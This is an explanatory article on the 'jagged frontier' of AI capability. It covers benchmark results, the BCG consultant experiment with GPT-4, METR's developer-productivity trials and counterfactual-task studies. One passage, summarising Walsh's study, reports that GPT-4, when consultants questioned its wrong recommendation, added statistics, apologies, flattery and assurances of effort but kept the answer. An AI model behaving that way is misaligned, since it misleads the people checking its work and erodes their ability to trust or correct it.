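# The jagged capability frontier: why people misjudge where AI reliability carries over

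## What is meant by a jagged frontier

The jagged frontier is the boundary between the tasks an AI system does well and the tasks it does badly, which is uneven when tasks are ranked by how hard they seem to people. The phrase mostly refers to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, many of which can now also process images and run computer programs. Two kinds of visual task illustrate it. One is following a line through a picture, such as a rope that crosses itself many times, and listing the labels it passes. The other is comparing shapes, for instance by counting the patches on a cloth that have exactly the same outline as a template. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) tested three people and several AI agents on both kinds. The people made no mistakes in following lines and got 94% of the comparisons right, so the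 comparisons were, if anything, slightly harder for them. Codex, an OpenAI agent that ran GPT-5.5 and could write its own image-processing code, solved only 1 of the 25 line-following items but at least 43% of the 35 comparisons.

Codex was more reliable at comparing shapes than at following lines because a short program can cut a template out of an image and measure other shapes against it. Following a rope through a realistic photograph is much harder to reduce to code, and when a tracing program jumped to the wrong strand, the agents tended not to notice. Without code, GPT-5.5 did badly at both tasks, getting 1 of 25 line-following items and 5 of 35 shape-comparison items right. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 10 of the 25 line-following items. Five pictures per task is a small sample, but no one could have predicted from people's scores that Codex would deserve more trust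 with comparing shapes than with following lines.

### Three claims under one name

People who call AI "jagged" may mean that its performance varies from task to task, that this variation does not match how hard the tasks are for people, or that people cannot predict where it will fail. These claims need different evidence, and a reader can accept one and doubt another.

Every agent is better at some tasks than others. A good surgeon may be bad at tax returns, and a language model may write better Python than poetry. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested AI models on about 100 programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases. The average score of seven models ranged from 2.5% on the hardest task to 69.5% on the easiest. Human programmers' scores would probably vary by task too.

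Calling the frontier jagged also implies that variation in AI performance does not follow human difficulty. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) tested this with 100 small puzzles of five types, given to people recruited online and to three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It measured difficulty for people by the time they took to reach a correct answer, and for models by the amount of reasoning text they produced before reaching one. Arithmetic puzzles, in which four whole numbers must be combined to make 24, were the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest type for the models and easier than average for people. Across all 100 puzzles, human and model difficulty correlated negatively, between −0.51 and −0.32. Within a single type of puzzle the correlation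 was positive, on average between 0.59 and 0.72. Human difficulty was therefore a decent guide to which of two mazes would be harder for a model, but a misleading guide to whether a maze would be harder than an arithmetic puzzle.

That study measured effort on puzzles that both sides could solve, not failure. The reversal also does not appear everywhere. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with children on six cognitive tasks and found that broadly the same tasks were hard for both, with a closer match for larger models. The differences were in details such as mental rotation, where flat shapes were easier than solid ones for children but harder for models. "Does not follow human difficulty" is therefore best read as "follows it only in part", and the extent depends on the tasks compared.

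The claim that people cannot tell in advance where AI will fail is about people as well as AI. If a model failed at every question about mirrors and at nothing else, its failures would be unrelated to what humans find difficult, yet anyone who had used it for a week would know what to avoid. Real models' failures are harder to predict. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why workers struggle to find the boundary. Models pick up abilities that nobody set out to give them, their wrong answers read as plausibly as their right ones, and developers offer so little guidance that users learn by trial and error. The boundary also moves as models improve. These are reasons to expect misjudgment, and the evidence for it came from the paper's experiment, in which management consultants with access to GPT-4 did worse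 than colleagues without it on a task beyond the frontier.

### Where the idea comes from

The observation is older than language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. In a later essay, *The Universal Robot*, he wrote that computers were about level with people in narrow reasoning such as chess, but a million times less capable at perceiving and moving about in the real world. The general claim that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse, became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, so these feel effortless, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less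 than 100,000 years old and feels hard because people have not yet mastered it.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, made the weaker and more defensible claim that difficulty for humans correlates weakly, at best, with difficulty for AI. He noted that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as people until the 2010s.

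Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks that even the famous version of this idea, Moravec's paradox, has little evidence behind it. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, he pointed out that nobody had tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but researchers don't work on a fair sample. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and mostly avoid those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are bound to look negatively correlated.

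This is a good objection, and it also applies to much of the evidence for jaggedness. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in which some well-known models, asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Their benchmark has 1,145 questions, each with an impossible premise hidden among distracting numbers, and the best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. But they built the benchmark by keeping questions that a strong model got wrong, and they say it does not estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

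Still, the jagged frontier is a more modest idea than Moravec's paradox, because it doesn't require that tasks hard for people be easy for machines, or the reverse. If a model performs very differently on just two tasks that people find equally hard, that is enough to show that the boundary is uneven. Measuring how uneven it is requires the fair sample that Narayanan asks for.

The name dates from September 18, 2023, when Dell'Acqua and his co-authors posted their study as a working paper. Its abstract describes a "jagged technological frontier" in which AI does some tasks easily, while others that seem about as difficult are beyond its capability. The version that *Organization Science* later published defines the frontier slightly differently, by whether AI assistance makes people's work better or worse. A task can fall inside the frontier under one definition and outside it under the other,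 since a person may misuse a tool that would have done well by itself. Most later writers use the term to describe the system's own performance.

On July 25, 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted about "jagged intelligence", his term for models that solve complex mathematics problems and then get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is the bigger number. Ethan Mollick, one of the working paper's authors, replied three minutes later with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase before. (The exchange is in Garson O'Toole's *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.)

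By 2026 the word had reached official documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, calls capabilities "jagged" because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Its examples of the simpler tasks are counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. That June, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wrote in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people but not in AI. Her claim is too strong as stated, given how well people and models agreed about the difficulty of puzzles of one type. But it draws attention to which tasks resemble each other rather than how hard they are, and people usually rely on resemblance when they decide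 whether to trust a model with something new.

### How developers make a language model

Developers train a language model in stages, starting with text prediction. The model receives a passage with the next word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks.) After "she put the kettle on to make some", the word "tea" should get a high probability and "gravel" almost none. A separate program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the actual next word more probable. Repeating this process over a vast body of web pages, books and transcripts teaches the model a great deal about language and the subjects people have written about.

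A model at this stage continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so developers train it further on conversations and on following instructions. As Mitchell explains in The Yale Review, much of this training relies on human workers, who pick the best of several responses. Developers then use those preferences to adjust the model again.

In 2025 another stage of training became standard, according to Karpathy's end-of-year essay *2025 LLM Year in Review*, which Willison (2025) quotes. Developers give the model problems, typically in mathematics and programming, whose answers a computer can check, and reward it for getting them right. Through this training, models learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back when an attempt fails. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out such intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and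 colleagues report that the gains have been largest on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Karpathy connects the training method to jaggedness, writing that abilities "spike" near the subjects where a computer can check the answers.

No stage of this process sorts tasks by how hard people find them. As a result, a model can solve hard problems and still fail at easy ones, as *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows on a small scale. Bhatia trained a small model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model learned to predict the next move the way a language model predicts the next word, and it solved 99.9% of 3,000 scrambled boards it had not seen before. When Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a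 few wrong moves, the first with over 97% confidence, and lost by trying to move a tile that could not move.

The training data caused the failure. Bhatia had scrambled the boards at random, and only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so his million examples contained almost no easy ones. A child would find the one-move board the easiest of all, but someone who knew how Bhatia had chosen his boards could have predicted the failure. Users of commercial models seldom know this much about the training data, and researchers often don't either. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) points out that in a large system we rarely know which intermediate quantities a task requires, or whether the model computes them, and that until we do, "jagged" describes the pattern without explaining it.

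### Difficulty and similarity

Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people. Researchers measure it by what share of people fail, how long people take, or how hard people rate the task. These measures can give different results. For example, nearly everyone can follow a rope and match outlines, so the two tasks have similar failure rates even if one takes more effort.

Task similarity needs two definitions. Human task similarity is the degree to which people regard two tasks as alike, so that success on one leads them to expect success on the other. Model task similarity is the degree to which a given model's success on one task correlates with its success on another. The model and figures in this table are invented.

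| Task | People who succeed | Model's success rate | Most similar task, to people | Most similar task, for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up a typed list of prices | 95% | 99% | Add up prices on a photographed receipt | Find the spelling mistake in a typed letter |
| Add up prices on a photographed receipt | 94% | 60% | Add up a typed list of prices | Find the spelling mistake in a photographed letter |
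| Find the spelling mistake in a typed letter | 94% | 98% | Find the spelling mistake in a photographed letter | Add up a typed list of prices |
| Find the spelling mistake in a photographed letter | 93% | 58% | Find the spelling mistake in a typed letter | Add up prices on a photographed receipt |

The model's accuracy on these tasks depends on whether the material is typed or photographed, so a blurrier camera would lower its scores on both photographed tasks. People instead group the tasks by the job to be done, such as adding or proofreading. Someone who had watched the model add up typed prices for a month would readily give it a photographed receipt, and would get a wrong total four times in ten. The model would be more reliable at proofreading a typed letter, even though that looks like a different job.

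Model task similarity is also specific to each model. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the task scores of the two strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT on six. The three models that Wang and colleagues tested were much more alike in which puzzles required more effort (0.76 to 0.88), so experience with one model sometimes carries over to another, but users cannot count on it.

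Jaggedness casts doubt on the inference that a system will do well on a task because it did well on similar ones. People ordinarily draw this inference from the system's track record, the set of past tasks on which someone has checked its answers.

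## Consultants using GPT-4 at Boston Consulting Group

The experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name is also the best-known evidence that skilled people can trust AI with the wrong task. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, ran it with researchers from four universities in May and June 2023. The 758 participants were mostly early in their careers and made up about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. They worked with GPT-4, then the most capable model available. They had good reason to try, because taking part honestly counted towards their annual bonus and BCG told managers which consultants had finished in the top 20%.

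*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment with two arms. In one, 385 consultants developed a new shoe, and in the other, 373 different consultants advised a clothing company. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline measure of ability. The researchers then randomly divided each arm into three groups. One worked without AI, one had GPT-4 in a chat window, and one had GPT-4 plus an "overview", about half an hour of instruction in how to prompt it. Because the assignment was random, any large difference between the groups is probably due to GPT-4 or the overview.

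### The shoe and the clothing brands

Consultants in the shoe arm had 90 minutes to complete 18 tasks that followed a product from first idea to launch. They had to think of at least ten shoes for a neglected market or sport, choose the best, describe a prototype, divide the market into segments, write slogans and a press release, and outline a 2,500-word article about the whole process. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the steps closely matched the company's own. Business school students graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

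One group of consultants had up to an hour for a single case about a clothing company. Kleding, which is fictional, has one brand each for men, women and children, and its chief executive wants to know which to invest in to increase revenue. The consultants received a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders, and wrote a recommendation of 500 to 750 words. The interview notes contained details that changed what the numbers in the seemingly complete spreadsheet meant. Anyone who read both carefully would choose a different brand from the one GPT-4 tended to recommend when given all the material. BCG uses similar cases to interview job applicants.

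| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average grade out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence grade out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with access to GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the shoe tasks, worked 25.1% faster and earned grades about 32% higher than those without it. The 2023 working paper reported a quality gain above 40%, but it used two graders for each answer, while the published version used three. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 31% and those in the top half by 11%.

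To check whether the business students had simply liked GPT-4's fluent prose, the researchers had design students with footwear experience grade all 18 tasks again. The design students' grades showed a slightly larger benefit from GPT-4. But when design students rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, GPT-4 raised scores by just 12% to 14%. The ideas themselves seem to have improved less than the written work as a whole.

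GPT-4 made consultants less accurate on the brand case. About 65% of those in the two GPT-4 groups combined recommended the right brand, compared with 84.5% of those without AI, a difference of 19 percentage points. The published paper's abstract mistakenly describes this as "19% less likely", but the relative fall is about 23%. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own report on the experiment, uses the 23% figure. The effect looks larger when measured by errors, since the share of wrong recommendations more than doubled, from 15.5% to about 35%.

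The consultants with GPT-4 also wrote more convincing recommendations. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence, and GPT-4 raised these scores whether or not the recommendation was correct. Without AI, correct recommendations averaged 6.0 and wrong ones 5.3. GPT-4 added 1.4 to 1.8 points to the wrong ones, after adjustment for the consultants' backgrounds and baseline scores, so a wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 tended to score higher than a correct one written without it. These numbers are rough, because only about 20 consultants in the group without AI were wrong. Still, a manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would have had no sign that more of those written with GPT-4 were wrong.

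### Why the overview may have hurt

Candelon and colleagues report that, in the overview, consultants in the brand arm learned about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve business problems, saw an example of it failing at reasoning and were advised not to rely on it heavily. They still did worse than consultants who had GPT-4 but no instruction, with 60% correct against 70.6%.

That gap could be partly luck. If the overview had no effect, a gap this large would still appear in roughly 8 or 9 of every 100 such experiments, and researchers usually require stronger evidence than that. It is safer to conclude that the warning did not help than that it made things worse.

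If the half-hour training did make things worse, one possible reason, proposed by Candelon and colleagues, is that it made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The timings fit this explanation. Consultants who had the training spent about five minutes less on the case than those with GPT-4 alone, although they could have used the full hour and BCG did not reward speed.

Another possibility is that the overview encouraged copying. In the working-paper version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the researchers measured copying with a score they called retainment. For each answer they found the most similar GPT-4 response and counted the fewest character edits needed to turn one text into the other. The score is

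retainment = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

so an answer pasted in unchanged scores 1. Consultants' averages clustered around 0.87, which for a single answer means changing a few words. Those with the overview copied more.

Copying was a good strategy on the shoe tasks. Candelon and colleagues found that consultants fell about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking for every 10% by which their answers departed from GPT-4's draft. Copying GPT-4's draft on the brand case would have meant recommending the wrong brand. But the researchers measured retainment only in the shoe arm, so nobody knows how much the overview increased copying on the brand case. High retainment can also come from skilled prompting, if a consultant improves GPT-4's response over several rounds and pastes in only the last one. The working paper does not establish whether simple copying or skilled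 prompting explains the high retainment.

The training may also have misled consultants about GPT-4's reliability. It ended with them practising with GPT-4 on the baseline task they had just done without it. In the clothing arm, that task was to advise the same company on whether to concentrate on its own stores, its franchises or its website, again using a spreadsheet and interviews. If GPT-4 did well, consultants saw it succeed at a task almost identical to the one it then failed. This is a guess, but it would explain why a general warning had so little effect.

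Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a later study of the chat logs of 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers on the brand case. When they questioned its first recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support it. When they pressed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the recommendation. Asking for a justification is a natural way to check a colleague's work, but with GPT-4 it mostly produced better arguments for the same answer.

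The education technology writer Stephen Downes points out that the model in this study dates from 2023, and he doubts that the business case has a correct answer. Kleding is fictional, so no later sales figures can show which brand was the best investment, and "correct" means the answer that BCG's case designers had in mind. But 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the same brand out of three. The materials evidently pointed to it, at least for people with a consultant's training, and GPT-4 led many of their colleagues away from it.

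### What one case can establish

The researchers designed the brand case so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong, starting from an existing interview case and adjusting it over several rounds of testing. They found this hard because GPT-4 was better than they had expected at tasks that consultants do well. The experiment shows that GPT-4 still gets some of these tasks wrong, and that it can mislead trained professionals on work they would usually get right alone. It doesn't show how common such tasks are. The researchers chose both the 18 tasks that GPT-4 helped with and the one where it made performance worse, so the ratio between them isn't evidence of frequency. The published paper acknowledges the use of a single difficult case as a limitation.

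By definition, a jagged frontier also requires tasks that seem about equally hard to people, and the paper's evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. BCG staff designed the two sets of tasks to be comparably complex. But different consultants did them, under different time limits, and graders scored the shoe tasks from 1 to 10 and the brand case as right or wrong, so the results cannot show that the two were equally difficult. The researchers registered their design and main analyses in advance, but they did not mention a jagged frontier in the registration, so the frontier is more an interpretation of the results than a hypothesis they set out to test.

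The consultants also didn't really choose which work to give to AI. BCG gave them GPT-4, and nearly all of them used it. They could have ignored its advice on the brand case, so the experiment is good evidence that people fail to notice when AI is wrong. It is weaker evidence about whether they would have chosen GPT-4 for that case themselves, or whether they believed it would be as reliable there as on other work. In later experiments, researchers asked people directly what they expected of a model.

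GPT-4 is also long out of date, and people now give AI work like weighing a spreadsheet against a few pages of interviews. There seems to be no published rerun of the brand case on a later model, so it is unknown whether current systems would solve it. BCG's *Pushing GenAI's Limits to Expand Capabilities* summarizes the nearest follow-up, in which general consultants attempted three data-science tasks that AI could not fully automate. On one of them, writing code to clean data, consultants with AI scored 86% of the standard set by professional data scientists, 49 points higher than consultants without it. The result shows that AI can extend what people can do, but because the tasks were different, it leaves open whether consultants would now catch an error like the one in the brand case.

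The experiment would remain relevant even if a newer model solved the case. The frontier would have moved, and consultants would still need a way to tell where it now was.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

The consultants never had to state how much they expected GPT-4 to help, but a 2025 trial of experienced programmers recorded such predictions. METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran the trial and described it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed,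 developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The developers predicted −24%. After finishing, they estimated −20%. The measured effect was +19%: AI had made them slower. Experts did no better, with economists predicting −39% and machine learning specialists −38%. The raw averages actually differed by 34%, but by chance the coin had put slightly harder work in the AI group, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' own predictions. With only 16 developers the estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%.

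The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their predictions of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times, for long and short tasks alike. This fits the idea of a jagged frontier, because knowing how hard a task is for a person did not tell them whether AI would help with it.

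More surprisingly, they still believed in the speed-up afterwards. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task twice, so a developer who spends two hours fixing a bug with AI never finds out that it would have taken an hour and forty minutes without it. Screen recordings showed that when developers were allowed to use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for responses and reviewing them. Some said this took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

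Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and used it when it did not help. They knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the work they knew best. The projects were old and averaged over a million lines of code. AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-term contributors had. Most of these causes were specific to this setting, so a programmer starting a small new project or working in unfamiliar code might well have been faster with the same tools.

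In the BCG trial, the consultants with GPT-4 worked faster but made more mistakes. In the developer trial, unreliable AI slowed the developers down instead, because their code had to meet their projects' high standards before anyone would accept it. Both groups used AI on work they knew well, yet neither noticed what had gone wrong.

By 2026 the slowdown had probably disappeared. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in completion time with AI was −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for the 47 new recruits. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

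METR regards even these estimates as unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would forbid it for half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task had taken. METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

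That conclusion depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up, and the first trial gave reason to doubt that they did. If they had held back tasks roughly at random, the remaining ones would give a fair estimate. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), offers some support for METR's view. It estimates a speed-up of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Under assumptions generous to AI about the missing tasks and developers, the overall speed-up is about 20%. Developers could therefore predict to some extent where AI would help, though a saving of 12% is far less than the 18 hours out of 20 that one of them had in mind.

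## Familiar tasks under changed rules, and unfamiliar chess positions

The consultants and programmers worked on whole jobs, and any two jobs differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference made the AI fail. Researchers can narrow this down by taking a task that a model does well and changing one of its usual conditions while keeping the method of solution the same. Addition in base 9, for example, is a counterfactual variant of ordinary addition. It looks like nearly the same task to anyone who knows how to add, so it seems reasonable to expect a model that succeeds at the familiar version to succeed at the changed one.

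Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested that promise with 11 tasks and four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2. A model may score well by reasoning, meaning it has learned a general method, or by reciting, meaning it has picked up habits that only work under the conditions most common in its training text.

### How the test works

Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output y under a set of background conditions w, which they call a world:

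f_w(x) = y

For addition, the background condition is the number base. The usual world is base 10, and the changed worlds are bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. The researchers keep the task f the same, change the world w and compare the model's accuracy. If both versions are equally hard, a lower score in the changed world means some of the model's skill depended on the usual world.

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, so in a sum such as 27 + 62, nine in one column becomes 1 in the next column to the left.

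1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine. Write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 makes eight, and the carried 1 makes nine. Write 0 and carry 1 again.
3. The carried 1 becomes the first digit, so the answer is 100.

In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100, which can be checked by converting to base 10. "27" means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and "62" means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. They add up to 81, which is 9 × 9, or "100" in base 9. Someone who slips back into base 10 will answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9 because base 9 has no digit 9.

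A model might fail because it ignored the instruction to use another base. To rule this out, the researchers gave each model a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the changed condition. For addition, they asked for the whole number after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 got 90% of these right in base 9.

Other tasks followed the same plan. The models had to predict the output of programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. They also had to judge whether four-move chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. In the card game SET, three cards form a set if, for each feature such as color or number, they are all the same or all different. The changed version reversed this rule for number, so exactly two of the three cards had to have the same number.

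The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent, first when it answered directly and then when the prompt added "Let's think step by step."

| Task and change | Usual, direct | Changed, direct | Usual, step by step | Changed, step by step | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, base 10 to base 9 | 100.0 | 23.4 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output, lists from 0 to lists from 1 | 58.4 | 18.6 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
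| Legal chess openings, knights and bishops swapped | 73.8 | 50.0 | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a set in SET, number rule reversed | 100.0 | 21.0 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-4 mostly understood the changed rules but still did much worse under them. Half of the chess openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4 did about that well. On most tasks, however, the models beat chance under the changed rules, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting are two ends of a continuum.

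### What helped, and which changes hurt most

Step-by-step prompting usually helped, most obviously in SET, where it nearly tripled GPT-4's score on the changed game. But it lowered GPT-4's accuracy at adding in base 8 from 82.3% to 60.2%. In a task that asked for the coordinates of three objects, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 79% to 98% with the usual compass directions, but lowered it from 34% to 13% when the directions were shuffled at random.

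Worked examples helped more. After 16 of them, GPT-4 scored 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. A user who knew that GPT-4 was weak in base 9 could have recovered most of the lost accuracy this way, but could not have inferred the weakness from its perfect record in base 10.

The differences between bases are the best evidence that familiarity matters. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got 82.3% right in base 8 and 63% in base 16, but only 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, and hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap, because the column method is the same in every base and base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 8 is. The compass task showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 did best when north and south were swapped (71% with step-by-step prompting), perhaps because some plotting software also has a vertical axis that points down.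 On the other altered maps it scored between 9% and 24%.

Results on longer sums also support this, though less clearly. When GPT-4 worked step by step, going from two digits to four cut its accuracy from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, and from 74% to 9.1% in base 16. Wu and colleagues take the smaller drop in base 10 as a sign of memorization. Some of the difference would appear even without memorization, because a model that makes more mistakes per digit loses more accuracy with each added digit. That effect alone could explain the drop in base 9, from 38.6% to 14.6%, but not the much larger one in base 16.

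Models that did better under the usual conditions generally also did better under the changed ones, so performance on familiar tasks was still a fair guide to which model was stronger overall. The compass task was a clear exception. GPT-4 with step-by-step prompting beat PaLM-2 on the normal map, by 98% to 84%, but when the researchers rotated the map by 180 degrees, PaLM-2 got 91% right and GPT-4 got 9%.

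### Would people do any better?

Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, at least without practice. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse under time pressure, but expect them to manage given enough time to think and correct themselves. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a person can do in principle, and performance, what that person does on a given occasion. On this view, people have the competence to add in any base, even if they perform poorly at first.

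This is a reasonable guess, but the researchers tested no people. They also concede that the models may not have had enough room to work the answers out. They reply that giving the models 16 worked examples gave them more room, and that a gap still remained in bases 9, 11 and 16.

If people also struggle in base 9, they will not be very surprised when a model does, and this part of the frontier is less uneven than it looks. They would be much less likely to foresee that GPT-4 could handle base 8 but not base 9.

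It is also hard to change a condition without making the task harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra symbol. Partly for this reason, the researchers chose bases both above and below 10. In another of their tasks, models had to name a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. A later dispute over letter puzzles was mainly about whether a changed rule adds an unnoticed step, and this time researchers tested people as well.

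### Puzzles with a reordered alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m, because the last letter moved one place along the alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved puzzles like this better than the average of 57 university students, and concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model without specific training.

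The ordinary alphabet appears throughout a model's training text, so critics tested models with other alphabets. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, argued that if GPT-3 could really reason by analogy, it should do about equally well with any alphabet, and they tried a made-up one. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with about 260 people and three GPT models. They moved between 2 and 20 letters to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and always showed the new alphabet with the puzzle.

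On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well however strange the alphabet was, while the models did worse on stranger alphabets. The contrast faded on more complicated puzzles, which people also found hard. They solved only 26% of the puzzles with three complications.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, accepted that GPT-4 did badly with a reordered alphabet, but disagreed about the cause. A reordered alphabet requires the solver to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting along lists. Their alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t, and a little later comes the run q a h v g m. One of their puzzles asks what k w b f should become if q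 a h v becomes q a h m:

1. Counting from zero, q, a, h and v are at positions 12, 13, 14 and 15.
2. The letter m is at position 17, so the last letter has moved two places.
3. In k w b f, the letter f is at position 6. Two places further on is t, so the answer is k w b t.

GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of such puzzles. When it could write and run code, it did about as well as people. Without being told to use code for counting, it wrote short programs to look up the positions and worked out the analogy itself. To check that code made the difference, the researchers told the same system not to run any, and accuracy dropped to 22.5%. Step-by-step prompting helped somewhat, but left GPT-4 well below people. When asked directly how far apart two letters of the new alphabet were, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time.

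In an earlier version of the paper (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), GPT-4 got nine out of ten puzzles of one kind wrong, even with code available. It used code to measure the gap between letters only in the one it got right.

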